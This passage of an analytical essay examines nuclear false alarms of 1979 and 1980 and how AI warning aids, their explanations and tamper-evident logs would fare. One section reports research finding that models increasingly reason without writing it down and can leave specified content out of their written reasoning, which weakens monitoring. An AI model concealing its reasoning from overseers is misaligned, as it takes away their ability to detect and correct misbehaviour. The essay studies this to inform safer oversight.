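| All cases, separate verdicts hidden | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| All cases, separate verdicts shown | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| Verdicts agree, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agree, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts disagree, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement as proof, although it was uninformative here, and did not use disagreement. Written explanations led people to follow correct advice more often but had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. People who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations judged 66.9 per cent of the prices correctly, while those who saw neither judged 61.8 per cent correctly. Following the AI every time would have been correct for 75 per cent.

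Accepting a model's advice more often, whether or not it is correct, helps when most of the advice is right. All warnings of nuclear attack so far have been false, so accepting them more often would do harm.

Officers might do better than these participants, who were amateurs, got no feedback and were never told what a disagreement meant. Agreement between a satellite and a radar is also real evidence, whereas both car verdicts came from the same language model. Mishra and colleagues suggest displaying the separate verdicts only when they conflict, stating how reliable the system is in such cases, and explaining the conflict itself. The last two suggestions fit the officer's task well, but the first would be a bad idea in missile warning because officers need to know when two kinds of sensor agree.

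Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions only somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, wrong suggestions misled people whether the AI gave them as labels, highlighting or written reasoning. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 per cent for people recruited online.

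*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Both give the reader something to check. These results favour a short display naming the first satellite and the second one, which reported nothing, over a fluent paragraph about why the spots look like missiles.

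### Written reasoning as evidence

A language model that summarised sensor reports for officers could also write out its reasoning before giving an answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is easy to read. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the model uses the text as working memory, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through it, though shorter reasoning can stay inside the network. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs.

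The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down has grown quickly. On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, along with a technical report. The report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

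Judging five bright spots may well take less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model could therefore reach its verdict internally, then write an argument that leaves out what decided it, with no intention to deceive. In its tests, AISI explicitly instructed models to leave content out, and it gave no figures for how often this happens in normal use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December (Lindsey, 2026) gives the same concern as one reason for inspecting models' internal activity directly. It also describes a growing need for forensic work on the causes of unwanted behaviour, which often depends on what a model was "thinking"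 when it acted. This work is much closer to the investigator's task than to the officer's.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own answer. This training helped in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. A warning aid trained this way might give a better account of its verdict. The officer should still check each statement in that account, and checking one such as "the second satellite has detected nothing" takes only seconds.

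### A faithful explanation of a false input

Suppose all these problems were solved, and every explanation were faithful, quick to read and safe from tampering. It still would not establish that the input was genuine. Software calculates the explanation from the input and the model, and nothing else. If a deceiver exactly copied the satellite data of a real launch, the network would produce the same score and the same explanation as for the real thing:

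P(explanation | this input, genuine) = P(explanation | this input, forged)

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the explanation adds no evidence about forgery beyond what the input already contains. The same is true of misplaced test data, such as the simulated raid in November 1979. A faithful explanation would have described hundreds of missiles approaching on plausible paths, which is what the data showed. Mishra and colleagues make a similar point about their experiment, where the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but added no new evidence about the car.

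Officers can't examine all the input in the time they have, but an explanation can show them where to look. The false display at the Strategic Air Command in June 1980 at least named the northern radars, so officers knew which sensors to ask NORAD about. In the imagined warning, an explanation that traces the score to the first satellite gives the officer a reason to check the second. The second satellite has reported nothing, which lowers the odds of a launch, but the officer might not have checked it without the explanation.

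I think this reply is right, but only if there is an independent sensor to check and enough time to check it. A deceiver who had interfered with both satellites would leave the officer with two matching sources and an explanation that correctly named both. If the display often traces false alarms to a single sensor, officers could also wrongly learn to assume that single-sensor alarms are false. Early in a real ICBM attack, before the radars can detect the missiles, a faithful explanation might also name only one satellite.

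## What records would let investigators find the cause?

To establish whether a model's input was genuine, investigators need records, made at the time, of what each sensor measured, what each computer passed on and what each person did. The model's explanation cannot establish this. American investigators had few such records for the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so parts of those alarms are still unexplained.

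### An error that nobody could repeat

After the simulated raid of 9 November 1979, NORAD set up a review board. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, compared it to the boards that investigate aircraft accidents. He summarised four months of work in a letter of March 1980, which the National Security Archive has published. The board had delayed its report for one last test on 14 February, but no test reproduced the failure of a machine called the Message Generator Recorder. Hartinger still didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

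Investigators therefore knew what the false data were and which machine was involved, but not how the data had reached the live displays, which made any remedy hard to judge. In the memorandum that Odom forwarded in November 1979, Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a recurrence impossible. The rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. This would prevent a careless connection, but it would do much less if the machine had malfunctioned during an authorised test. Within four months, test data went out as real twice more, by other routes.

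On 6 March 1980, a wrongly set switch in Australia released test data, and officials disagreed about who had made the mistake. The file from the Joint Chiefs of Staff contains two memoranda dated the next day. According to one, staff told the operator in Australia to throw the switch, and the operator put it in the wrong position. In the other, William Perry, an under secretary of defense, wrote that an operator at Buckley in Colorado had ordered the wrong position. A recording of the order would have shown which account was correct.

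### A chip that would not fail again

Investigators of the June 1980 alarms could not check whether similar errors had happened before because NORAD had kept no records of earlier computer and communications errors. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD also had no way of knowing what it was sending to the other command posts.

Engineers analysed some data recordings after 3 June, but the talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* doesn't list what they covered. According to the paper, the alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June all involved the same computer configuration, different numbers at different posts, and sudden large counts. Soon after the 3 June alarm, Brzezinski told Carter that NORAD's two computer systems were connected but had apparently behaved differently. These observations were consistent with a fault in the equipment that prepared one system's outgoing messages. When NORAD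 ran the same configuration again on 6 June, the fault recurred and a new program meant to catch it failed.

A task force of outside experts reviewed the system at NORAD on 11 and 12 June, Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen reported to Brown two days later. According to the National Security Archive, the experts thought one integrated circuit was the most likely cause but were not certain. On 12 July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had "been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests".

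The Archive thinks this conflicts with the senators' statement that NORAD had reproduced the error on 6 June, but both can be true. NORAD ran the whole system on 6 June and later tested the suspected circuit. An intermittent fault can depend on heat, voltage, a poor contact or the content of a message, and removing a part may change any of these.

Silver tarnish on the chip's pins was one possible explanation, since pulling a chip out of its socket can scrape the contacts clean. Texas Instruments, Hauser Labs, the Air Force Academy's chemists and Ford Aerospace all investigated and concluded that tarnish had not contributed. Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, also named the chip itself, a 74175, as the cause. Hart and Goldwater report this conclusion without giving the evidence for it. GAO lists Ford Aerospace among the contractors for the communications software, so the company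 had some interest in blaming hardware.

The usual account, in which the chip replaced zeros with 2s, also doesn't explain every number on the displays. According to Brown's memorandum in the Department of Defense file, displays showed 9,000 missiles at the alternate centre in Maryland on 28 May and 6 at the Pentagon on 6 June. A 74175 chip stores four binary digits, or bits, enough for one decimal digit in the usual code.

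| Decimal digit | Four-bit code | Wrong bits if the true digit was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | None |
| 2 | 0010 | One |
| 6 | 0110 | Two |
| 9 | 1001 | The other two |

If the equipment used this code and held each digit in the chip, one bad bit could explain the 2s but not the 6 or the 9. Those digits would have required the whole chip to malfunction at times, which is possible because its four storage cells share a timing signal and a reset line. Another part may also have been at fault, or somebody may have misread a display. Copies of the outgoing messages would have narrowed down the possible causes.

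That summer and autumn, engineers also checked more than 400 circuits, comprising over 3,000 wires, corrected wiring errors, and rewired the distribution of 5-volt and 12-volt power. Chips of this family run on 5 volts, so a weak supply could make a chip with no defect malfunction. Hart and Goldwater do not connect these repairs with the false alarms, and there may be no connection. But when engineers repair several things at once, the fact that the trouble stopped does not show which repair was needed.

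GAO attributed the June alarms to "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages". This is compatible with the finding that a chip was at fault, because the chip produced the wrong numbers and the software didn't catch them before they went out to the command posts.

### What NORAD changed

NORAD added programs that traced each message through every stage of preparation and compared what went out with what had come in. Officers also got a display of outgoing messages, with an alarm whenever one reported missiles. GAO adds that NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning. This gave a person a chance to stop a false warning, but it also made real warnings depend on another human step.

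Engineers also added error-checking codes, including a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats a message as a long binary number, divides it by an agreed number using arithmetic without carrying, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. With the small divisor 1011, the digit 0 (0000) has the remainder 000, while 2 (0010) has the remainder 110. If a faulty chip turned a 0 into a 2 after the sender had attached 000, the receiver would calculate 110 and reject the message. If the chip changed the digit before the sender calculated the remainder, the wrong message would pass, so the code has to cover the whole path. The code doesn't protect against an intruder, who can calculate a new remainder for an altered message.

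The simplest repair was probably the best. NORAD stopped testing its lines with blank attack messages and sent ordinary communications checks instead. These had no field for the number of missiles, so a faulty digit could no longer look like an attack.

NORAD also got the separate test site it had wanted before November 1979. It cost $16 million and began limited operation on 29 September 1980. Hart and Goldwater write that the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. Engineers could now test software there without using the live system, and could presumably try to reproduce some faults without alarming bomber crews.

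GAO expected the site to prevent another alarm like that of November 1979. Four years later, GAO's head, Charles Bowsher, told Congress that false events "have not stopped". He did not say in his testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), what kind of events these were or whether any had led to an alert.

### What a log should contain

The gaps in these investigations suggest what a warning system should record. In the table below, "provenance" means a record of where data came from and what was done to it on the way.

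| Record | Past case in which it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, with the sensor's condition | The Mt. Hebo radar's false track of October 1979, which the official reports blame on a falling rocket body, though Odom had doubts at the time |
| Times from synchronised clocks | The alarms of June 1980, for which official documents give different times |
| Provenance at every step | The chip, which changed messages between NORAD's computers and the other posts |
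| Labels on test and exercise data | The simulated raid of November 1979 |
| Operators' actions and voice calls | The disputed order about the switch in Australia |
| Copies in independent storage | Any case in which a fault or an intruder damages the main record |

Investigators need records timed by a common clock. The NORAD talking paper puts the first false threat of 3 June at 0525, about three hours later than the 2:26 a.m. Washington time that Hart and Goldwater give. For 6 June the paper gives 1949 and the senators give 3:38 p.m., a gap of four hours and 11 minutes. A single time-zone difference can't explain both gaps. The paper also lists missiles on the Pentagon's display at 0521, marked as no threat, four minutes before the first false threat at the Strategic Air Command. Brown's account omits these missiles, which could have been an early sign of the fault or a real, harmless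 launch.

If each clock may be wrong by up to *e* seconds, investigators can be sure which of two events came first only when the recorded times differ by more than 2*e*. Computers pass on a message in thousandths of a second, so investigators tracing a false number through them need clocks that agree at least that closely.

Exercise labels have to stay attached to the data through every computer that handles it. A system could refuse to show labelled data on live screens, but it also needs a rule for data that has lost its label. Each sensor could add a "live" mark, and the system could treat anything without one as doubtful. Since the mark could also fail during a real attack, the system should show unmarked data with a caution instead of discarding it.

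Records of what people did would help investigators establish how far an alert went. GAO lists the 6 June 1980 alert among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House recorded at the time that it had not gone that far. Hart and Goldwater also leave it off their list, so GAO is probably wrong. A log of who joined which conference would have prevented the confusion.

The storage should have its own power and a connection that can receive data but not send commands back. Bowsher testified that when NORAD's mountain headquarters lost commercial electricity in the late 1970s, its warning computers had no power for five or six minutes until another source came on. A recorder on the same supply would have lost power too, and recorded nothing during the minutes investigators would most need to examine.

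### Running a learned system again

A network that mistakes sunlit clouds for missiles leaves no broken part to examine, so investigators have to run it again. For that they need four more things:

- The exact input, meaning the numbers that entered the network as well as the raw image, because software may have cropped or rescaled the image first.
- The model version, including every weight.
- The settings, such as the alarm threshold, numerical precision, software libraries, type of processor and any random numbers.
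- The intermediate scores, at least the separate result for each sensor.

Replay means running recorded inputs through the same system again to see whether it produces the same output. It may not, because computers round their sums, and the rounded total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and after adding the second 0.4 it still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

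Neural networks add up millions of numbers, and many processors work on parts of each sum at once. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists several things that change the order of addition, including the type of processor, how a program splits up a calculation and how many requests it handles together (the batch size). Batch size changes with demand. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying load as the main reason online language models give different answers to the same question.

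The effects can be large in language models even when engineers turn off random sampling and the model always picks the word with the highest score. If two words have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can reverse their order, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Outputs varied across these setups when models used the common 16-bit number formats, especially for models that reason at length, but the variation nearly vanished with 32-bit numbers. Thinking Machines Lab published code that keeps the order of addition the same whatever the batch size. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) still described the problem as large enough to invalidate some benchmark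 tests.

An image classifier should be easier to replay than a language model, since it gives one score and does not build on its own earlier words. Rounding might change a score from 0.9700 to 0.9699, which matters only if the alarm threshold lies between them. Investigators could compare scores within a small tolerance, but they should also have the original score. If a model summarised the sensor data in words, investigators would need the exact text that officers read, because a replay might produce a different summary.

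A replay that fails to match the original output can still help investigators narrow down the cause. If 300 reruns never produce that output, they can be 95 per cent confident that the recorded setup produces it less than 1 per cent of the time. Either the log is incomplete, perhaps because it omits the random numbers, or something outside the recorded setup, such as a hardware fault or tampering, affected the original run. Investigators can then compare the intermediate scores from the original run and the replay to find the first stage where they differ. Similarly, records of what entered and left the message equipment would have let engineers trace the June 1980 chip failure to that equipment without making it happen again, though they would still have had to find the faulty part inside.

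### How a hash chain exposes changes

A log is useful only if nobody has rewritten it. One protection uses a hash, a short number that a program calculates from a record of any length. The same record always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the program calculates each new hash from the new record and the previous hash:

hash of record *n* = H(record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

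A toy hash chain can use missile counts. It starts at 1. For each message, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the missile count, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. Suppose someone later changes the second count from 2 to 0.

| Message | True count | Original hash | Altered count | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 51 | 0 | 49 |
| 3 | 200 | 52 | 200 | 38 |

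An investigator who had kept the final hash, 52, would recalculate the chain, get 38 and know that somebody had altered a record. In this simple example, anyone could hide the change by also changing 200 to 214, which brings the final hash back to 52. SHA-256, a real hash function, produces one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and no one knows a practical way to find a second record that gives the same value.

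An intruder who controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate every later hash. The recorder therefore has to send its latest hash elsewhere, perhaps to the other command posts once a second. The intruder would then have to change those copies as well, or alter the record before its hash was sent.

The chain cannot show that the first reading was true. If a satellite registers sunlight as a missile, or a forger inserts a false reading before the data reach the recorder, the log will preserve the error. The simulated raid of November 1979 would have produced a valid chain. Investigators would know only when the data arrived and that nobody had changed them since.

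Digital signatures identify the device that made a record. A sensor signs its data with a secret key, and others can check the signature with the matching public key. But someone who stole the key or took control of the sensor could still produce valid signatures.

Findings from late 2026 affect which signatures a log should use. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old system with short keys. One gets round older protections on signatures, so a new log should not rely on 1024-bit RSA. Later that month, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems in lattice mathematics, on which the American signature standard ML-DSA depends. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA but expects the attack to improve. In December, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed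 separate discoveries about cryptography now in use. These are unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how they affect signatures.

None of the published findings is an attack on hash chains. Someone who learned in 2035 to forge signatures could produce a convincing record for 2026, but its hash would not match those that other command posts stored in 2026. A log could also carry a second signature that depends only on hash functions, and its keepers could re-sign old records before a signature method becomes unsafe.

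### The alarm of 3 June 1980 with a full log

If NORAD had kept such a log on 3 June 1980, its contents would have depended on what caused the display to show 200 missiles.

| Record | Failed chip | Intruder adding false missiles | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and radar data | No launches | No launches, unless the intruder reached the sensors | Launches, then radar tracks at the expected times |
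| Counts entering the message equipment | Zeros | Zeros, or false counts if the intruder acted earlier | Counts that match the sensors |
| Outgoing messages | Scattered wrong digits | Any numbers the intruder chose | The same counts |
| Equipment's program and access records | Approved program, no unexplained access | Perhaps a changed program or an unexplained command | Approved program, no unexplained access |
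| Replay on sound equipment | Zeros | Zeros, or the same false counts if they were in the input | The same counts |

The sensor data would distinguish a real attack from a malfunction or spoofing if the sensors were working and nobody had tampered with them. Comparing the counts before and after the message equipment would show where the numbers went wrong, but not why. The study that compared power-system measurements with network and program logs had the same limitation. To tell a failed chip from an intruder who had changed the equipment's program to insert random 2s, investigators would need a copy of the program as it was running, the access records and the hardware itself.

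A careful intruder might leave no trace in the access records. If the chip then passed every test, as it did in July 1980, investigators could conclude that a fault was more likely, but they could not rule out tampering. A full log would let them say how much they had checked.

More than one column can apply at once. If the Soviet Union had launched missiles while the chip was failing, the sensor data would have shown the attack and the outgoing messages would have contained wrong counts.

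### Flight recorders and a European law

Hartinger's comparison with an aircraft accident board was apt, but such a board can usually rely on a flight recorder. A modern airliner stores about 25 hours of measurements in a crash-resistant unit and also records cockpit sound. When a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, its recorder showed that readings from two sensors measuring the angle of the airflow had differed by about 20 degrees. The flight-control software had used only one of the sensors. If the recorder had kept only that sensor's readings, investigators would have lost their best clue. They still needed repair records to trace the difference to a sensor that someone had probably miscalibrated.

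A good record can also be overwritten before investigators save it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737, which landed safely. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. A warning log should automatically protect records from the relevant period against overwriting as soon as officers begin a conference.

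The purpose of an investigation affects what people are willing to record. Under international rules, air accident investigations aim to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Petrov's superiors, by contrast, reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook. Officers who expect such treatment have a reason to write down as little as possible.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Companies that supply or use these systems generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act would not cover a nuclear-warning model, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

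Even without that exclusion, the Act would require less than investigators of a false alarm need. Its general logging rule does not require intermediate scores or enough detail for an exact replay. Six months would also be a short time to keep logs. NORAD's board took four months to report on the November 1979 false alarm, and the National Security Archive was still trying to obtain that report in 2012. Armed forces could adopt automatic logging but would have to write a stricter rule.

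### Secrecy, storage and new targets

Storing the data should be affordable. The older American warning satellites took roughly 100 million readings in each ten-second sweep. At two bytes a reading, that is about 1.7 terabytes a day, or about 50 terabytes a month, for each satellite. If the system kept a month of data and then saved only the hour around each possible threat, the 255 conferences of 1983 would have added about 18 terabytes. Getting the data to the ground is harder, because the older satellites discarded nearly all of it on board. A newer satellite could hold a few hours of raw data and send down the part that investigators asked for.

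Secrecy is the more serious obstacle. A full log would reveal how faint a launch the satellites can detect, where coverage has gaps and how long officers take to respond. Governments are slow to release even old summaries. Dinneen's memorandum of June 1980 came out in 2012 with passages cut, and the version an appeals panel declassified in January 2025 still omits what commanders had to do when a warning appeared. Brown promised Carter that he would be "brutally honest internally" and make the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

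The military could give the latest hash to an outside body, such as a court or a committee of Congress, without handing over any records. If each record includes some random data, the hash reveals practically nothing about the record's contents. When officials later released a record, the outside body could check that nobody had altered it. The outside body could not tell whether officials had failed to record something, so inspectors would also need access to the recorder.

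A log would attract intruders. Someone who read it could learn which forgeries operators had noticed and which they had missed. An intruder who destroyed it could keep investigators from finding the cause, and one who planted false entries could lead them to wrongly blame a malfunction, an officer or another country. The recorder might also give intruders a new route into the live system, so data should flow only from the live system to the recorder. Storing encrypted copies at several sites protects against destruction but gives spies more places to break into. Dividing the decryption key among several officials would make theft harder, though investigators would then need all or most of those officials to read the log.

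## What can be decided before the cause is known?

NORAD's board investigated the false attack warning of November 1979 for four months without finding its cause, but officers had rejected the warning in less than six minutes. Decisions made while missiles may be in flight have to come long before such an investigation can begin.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes the timetable for an American president who wants to launch before Soviet or Russian warheads land. Of an ICBM's 30-minute flight, planners allow at least five minutes for launching Minuteman missiles, which leaves at most 25 for detection, the operators' assessment, the call to the president and the decision. The six minutes of November 1979 would have used about a quarter of that time. For a submarine-launched missile, Marsh gave the president at most three minutes.

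| Decision | What has to be clear first | Does the cause of a false alarm matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Send bomber crews to their aircraft | An attack is possible | No |
| Put aircraft in the air | An attack is likely enough to justify a step that the other side may see | No |
| Retaliate | An attack is under way, and who launched it | Only in that leaders must rule out every kind of false alarm |
| Go on using the same equipment | Where the false data came in, and whether someone put them there | Yes |
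| Explain the alarm to the other side | Whether anyone interfered | Yes |

Telling a fault from spoofing matters most in the last two rows. At the end of the 6 June 1980 incident, NORAD switched to a standby computer, which was a sensible response to a failed chip. But if an intruder had sent the false counts, the standby computer might have had the same weakness, and the intruder could have chosen when to send more. Until officers know whether the cause was a fault or an intruder, they are safest relying on sensor feeds that pass through neither computer.

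### New orders for the bombers

Hart and Goldwater defended sending bomber crews to their aircraft early, because the aircraft had very few minutes to escape and because senior leaders controlled the many further steps between starting engines and a nuclear mission. But after the June alarms, the military replaced the old rule, an alert on any indication of attack, with three stricter ones:

- Under most conditions, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare data coming directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD.
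- On 12 and 27 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered that no one raise the readiness of forces or move them in response to machine-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.
- NORAD's commander had to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions, according to a Pentagon fact sheet that the National Security Archive published.

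The first order may not have taken effect immediately. On 13 June, Brown still told Carter that any indication of missiles, false or not, would lead the Strategic Air Command to take precautions, though he may have been describing the previous week's practice.

Comparing two sets of data takes little time, and officers at the Strategic Air Command did it within a minute in November 1979. Under the new rules, bomber crews would probably have stayed in their barracks on 3 and 6 June 1980, because the false missiles appeared only in NORAD's data. But the rules would not have prevented an alert over the Mt. Hebo radar's track in October 1979 or the Soviet training launch of March 1980, because in both cases a sensor had reported a missile.

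The rules could also delay an alert during a real attack. The northern radars reported only to NORAD, so the satellites were the Strategic Air Command's only direct check on an ICBM warning. If an attacker had blinded the satellites, the crews would have lacked direct confirmation when they needed to move. The exception for unusual conditions presumably covered such a case.

Learned systems could make these rules impossible to follow. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant at the Buckley ground station in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning and can't see the raw data because new machine-learning tools have made it inaccessible. The orders of June 1980 depend on officers being able to see data that the suspect software has not processed. If a learned model turns each satellite's images into a score before anyone sees them, that score is also machine-generated threat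 data, even if the display labels it as coming from the sensor.

Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the job of judging whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to one, because both would come at a time of great tension and call for different judgements. Another good reason to separate them is that a commander who stands to lose the bombers has an incentive to move them early, and so might treat a doubtful warning as real.

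### Should a president be able to launch on a warning?

The Joint Chiefs defined launch-on-warning and launch-under-attack identically, as a launch after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Marsh used the second term only for warnings that two types of sensor had confirmed. Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2019 contain the main arguments about launching at that stage.

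Carter's Pentagon wanted the option to strengthen deterrence, since an attacker could not be sure of catching American missiles in their silos. Odom doubted the warning systems and also thought the launch would achieve little, because the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos and their explosions could destroy American warheads that arrived later. According to another critique from Carter's administration, a president could decide within a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do ..."

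Under President Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning, the United States would not rely on launch-on-warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it would do. This policy probably helps deterrence, but it does not help a president during a false alarm, who would still have the option to launch on warning and only minutes to reject it.

### The Soviet practice of waiting

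Soviet planners considered launch-on-warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Podvig reconstructs the procedure that they adopted instead:

1. The warning system raised an alarm and graded it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. Once the General Staff had validated the alarm, its duty officer set up a conference call. The call probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
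3. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command. In peacetime the equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it able to.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, which would normally be the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against one. They might not have retaliated for a single explosion, which could have been an accident.

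Leaders could give the preliminary command on weak evidence and still decide not to fire, as with the order that sends bomber crews to their aircraft. But it was a much more serious step because it removed a physical barrier to launching. It also gave a reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch, in case an attack killed the leaders. The reserve post first had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post. A false alarm alone could not have met those conditions.

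The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The Soviet Union also gave up less by waiting than the United States would have. It had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had almost no time to decide on a launch before impact. In the early 1980s it began preparing to fire while an attack was still going on, but even then the order was to come only after the first explosions.

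Russia's published doctrine now goes further. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies. In 2024 it added reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which presumably include aircraft. Podvig accepts that the doctrine allows a launch on warning data alone. But he suspects Russia may have chosen the wording to keep an attacker uncertain, and he thinks the underlying procedure has probably stayed much the same. Bruce Blair, by contrast, argued that launch-on-warning had become central to Soviet and later Russian strategy as the warning systems improved.

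Podvig's reading seems plausible, since Reagan's directive used ambiguity for the same purpose. But outsiders can't confirm it, and American planners have to consider that Blair may be right. Much also depends on what "reliable" means. If satellites and radars must agree, a satellite alarm caused by a sunlit cloud could not meet the standard on its own.

### Requiring proof before retaliation

Falcone and colleagues want the United States to replace launch-under-attack with a posture called decide-under-attack, which James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD, proposed. After a warning, the president could order some or all nuclear forces to attack after a delay. For example, the president might ready the submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false.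 If it proved real and the president was dead or out of contact, the forces would still have their instructions.

This would help against both kinds of spoofing. Someone faking an attack to provoke a launch would have to keep up the deception for longer. An attacker hoping to paralyse the president with confusing data would gain less, because the president would no longer have to choose between firing and doing nothing before the warheads landed.

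The article leaves one important point unclear. The president "can cancel the strike", which suggests that forces would carry out a delayed order unless they heard otherwise. But it also describes a response that waits for more evidence, such as agreement between additional sensors or confirmation that weapons have landed. These are different rules, and they would have different results if the president had given an order:

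| Situation | Launch before impact | Delayed order that stands unless cancelled | Delayed order that requires confirmed explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, communications working | Mistaken launch | President cancels | No launch |
| False alarm, communications cut | Mistaken launch | Mistaken launch | No launch |
| Real attack, president survives | Missiles leave before warheads land | Surviving forces retaliate | Surviving forces retaliate |
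| Real attack, president killed after giving the order | Missiles leave before warheads land | Surviving forces retaliate | Surviving forces retaliate, if they can confirm the explosions |

Falcone and colleagues concede that an adversary might fake a convincing attack on several systems, wait for the president's order and then cut communications. They reply that the delay would give the president time to find another way to reach the forces, since no real attack would have destroyed the alternatives. That is reasonable, but a rule that required confirmed explosions would not depend on the president restoring contact. But such a rule would require crews to have a trustworthy way to detect distant explosions, and an attacker could try to interfere with that too.

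Presidents might also give a launch order too readily if they could revoke it, even on warnings they would otherwise have ignored. If one cancellation in 1,000 failed to reach a crew, a delayed order given on a false alarm would be 1,000 times less likely to start a war than an immediate launch, but it would still carry some risk.

The older objection to any delay is that the United States could lose its forces and command posts. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy the radars and many of the command posts, leaving the country to depend mainly on whatever had taken off in time. They therefore considered it very important to use the few minutes before the first impact.

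Falcone and colleagues answer the concern about missiles well. They cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike in their silos. They also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian strike than before it, because many of the targets are Russian silos that the strike would have emptied. The danger to command posts is harder to dismiss. A delayed order helps because the president gives it while communications still work, but the president has to be reachable within those few minutes. If nobody reaches the president in time, neither posture helps, and control depends on arrangements for successors.

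### A protest and a late reply

An alert can look like preparation for an attack. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert and set off a "chain reaction". One official would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already raised the matter with Carter in an oral message, which his ambassador delivered on 13 November 1979, four days after the false raid. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) forwarded the text to the president. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent." He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told the president or the defense secretary, and warned that the world could come to the edge of a precipice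 without their knowledge.

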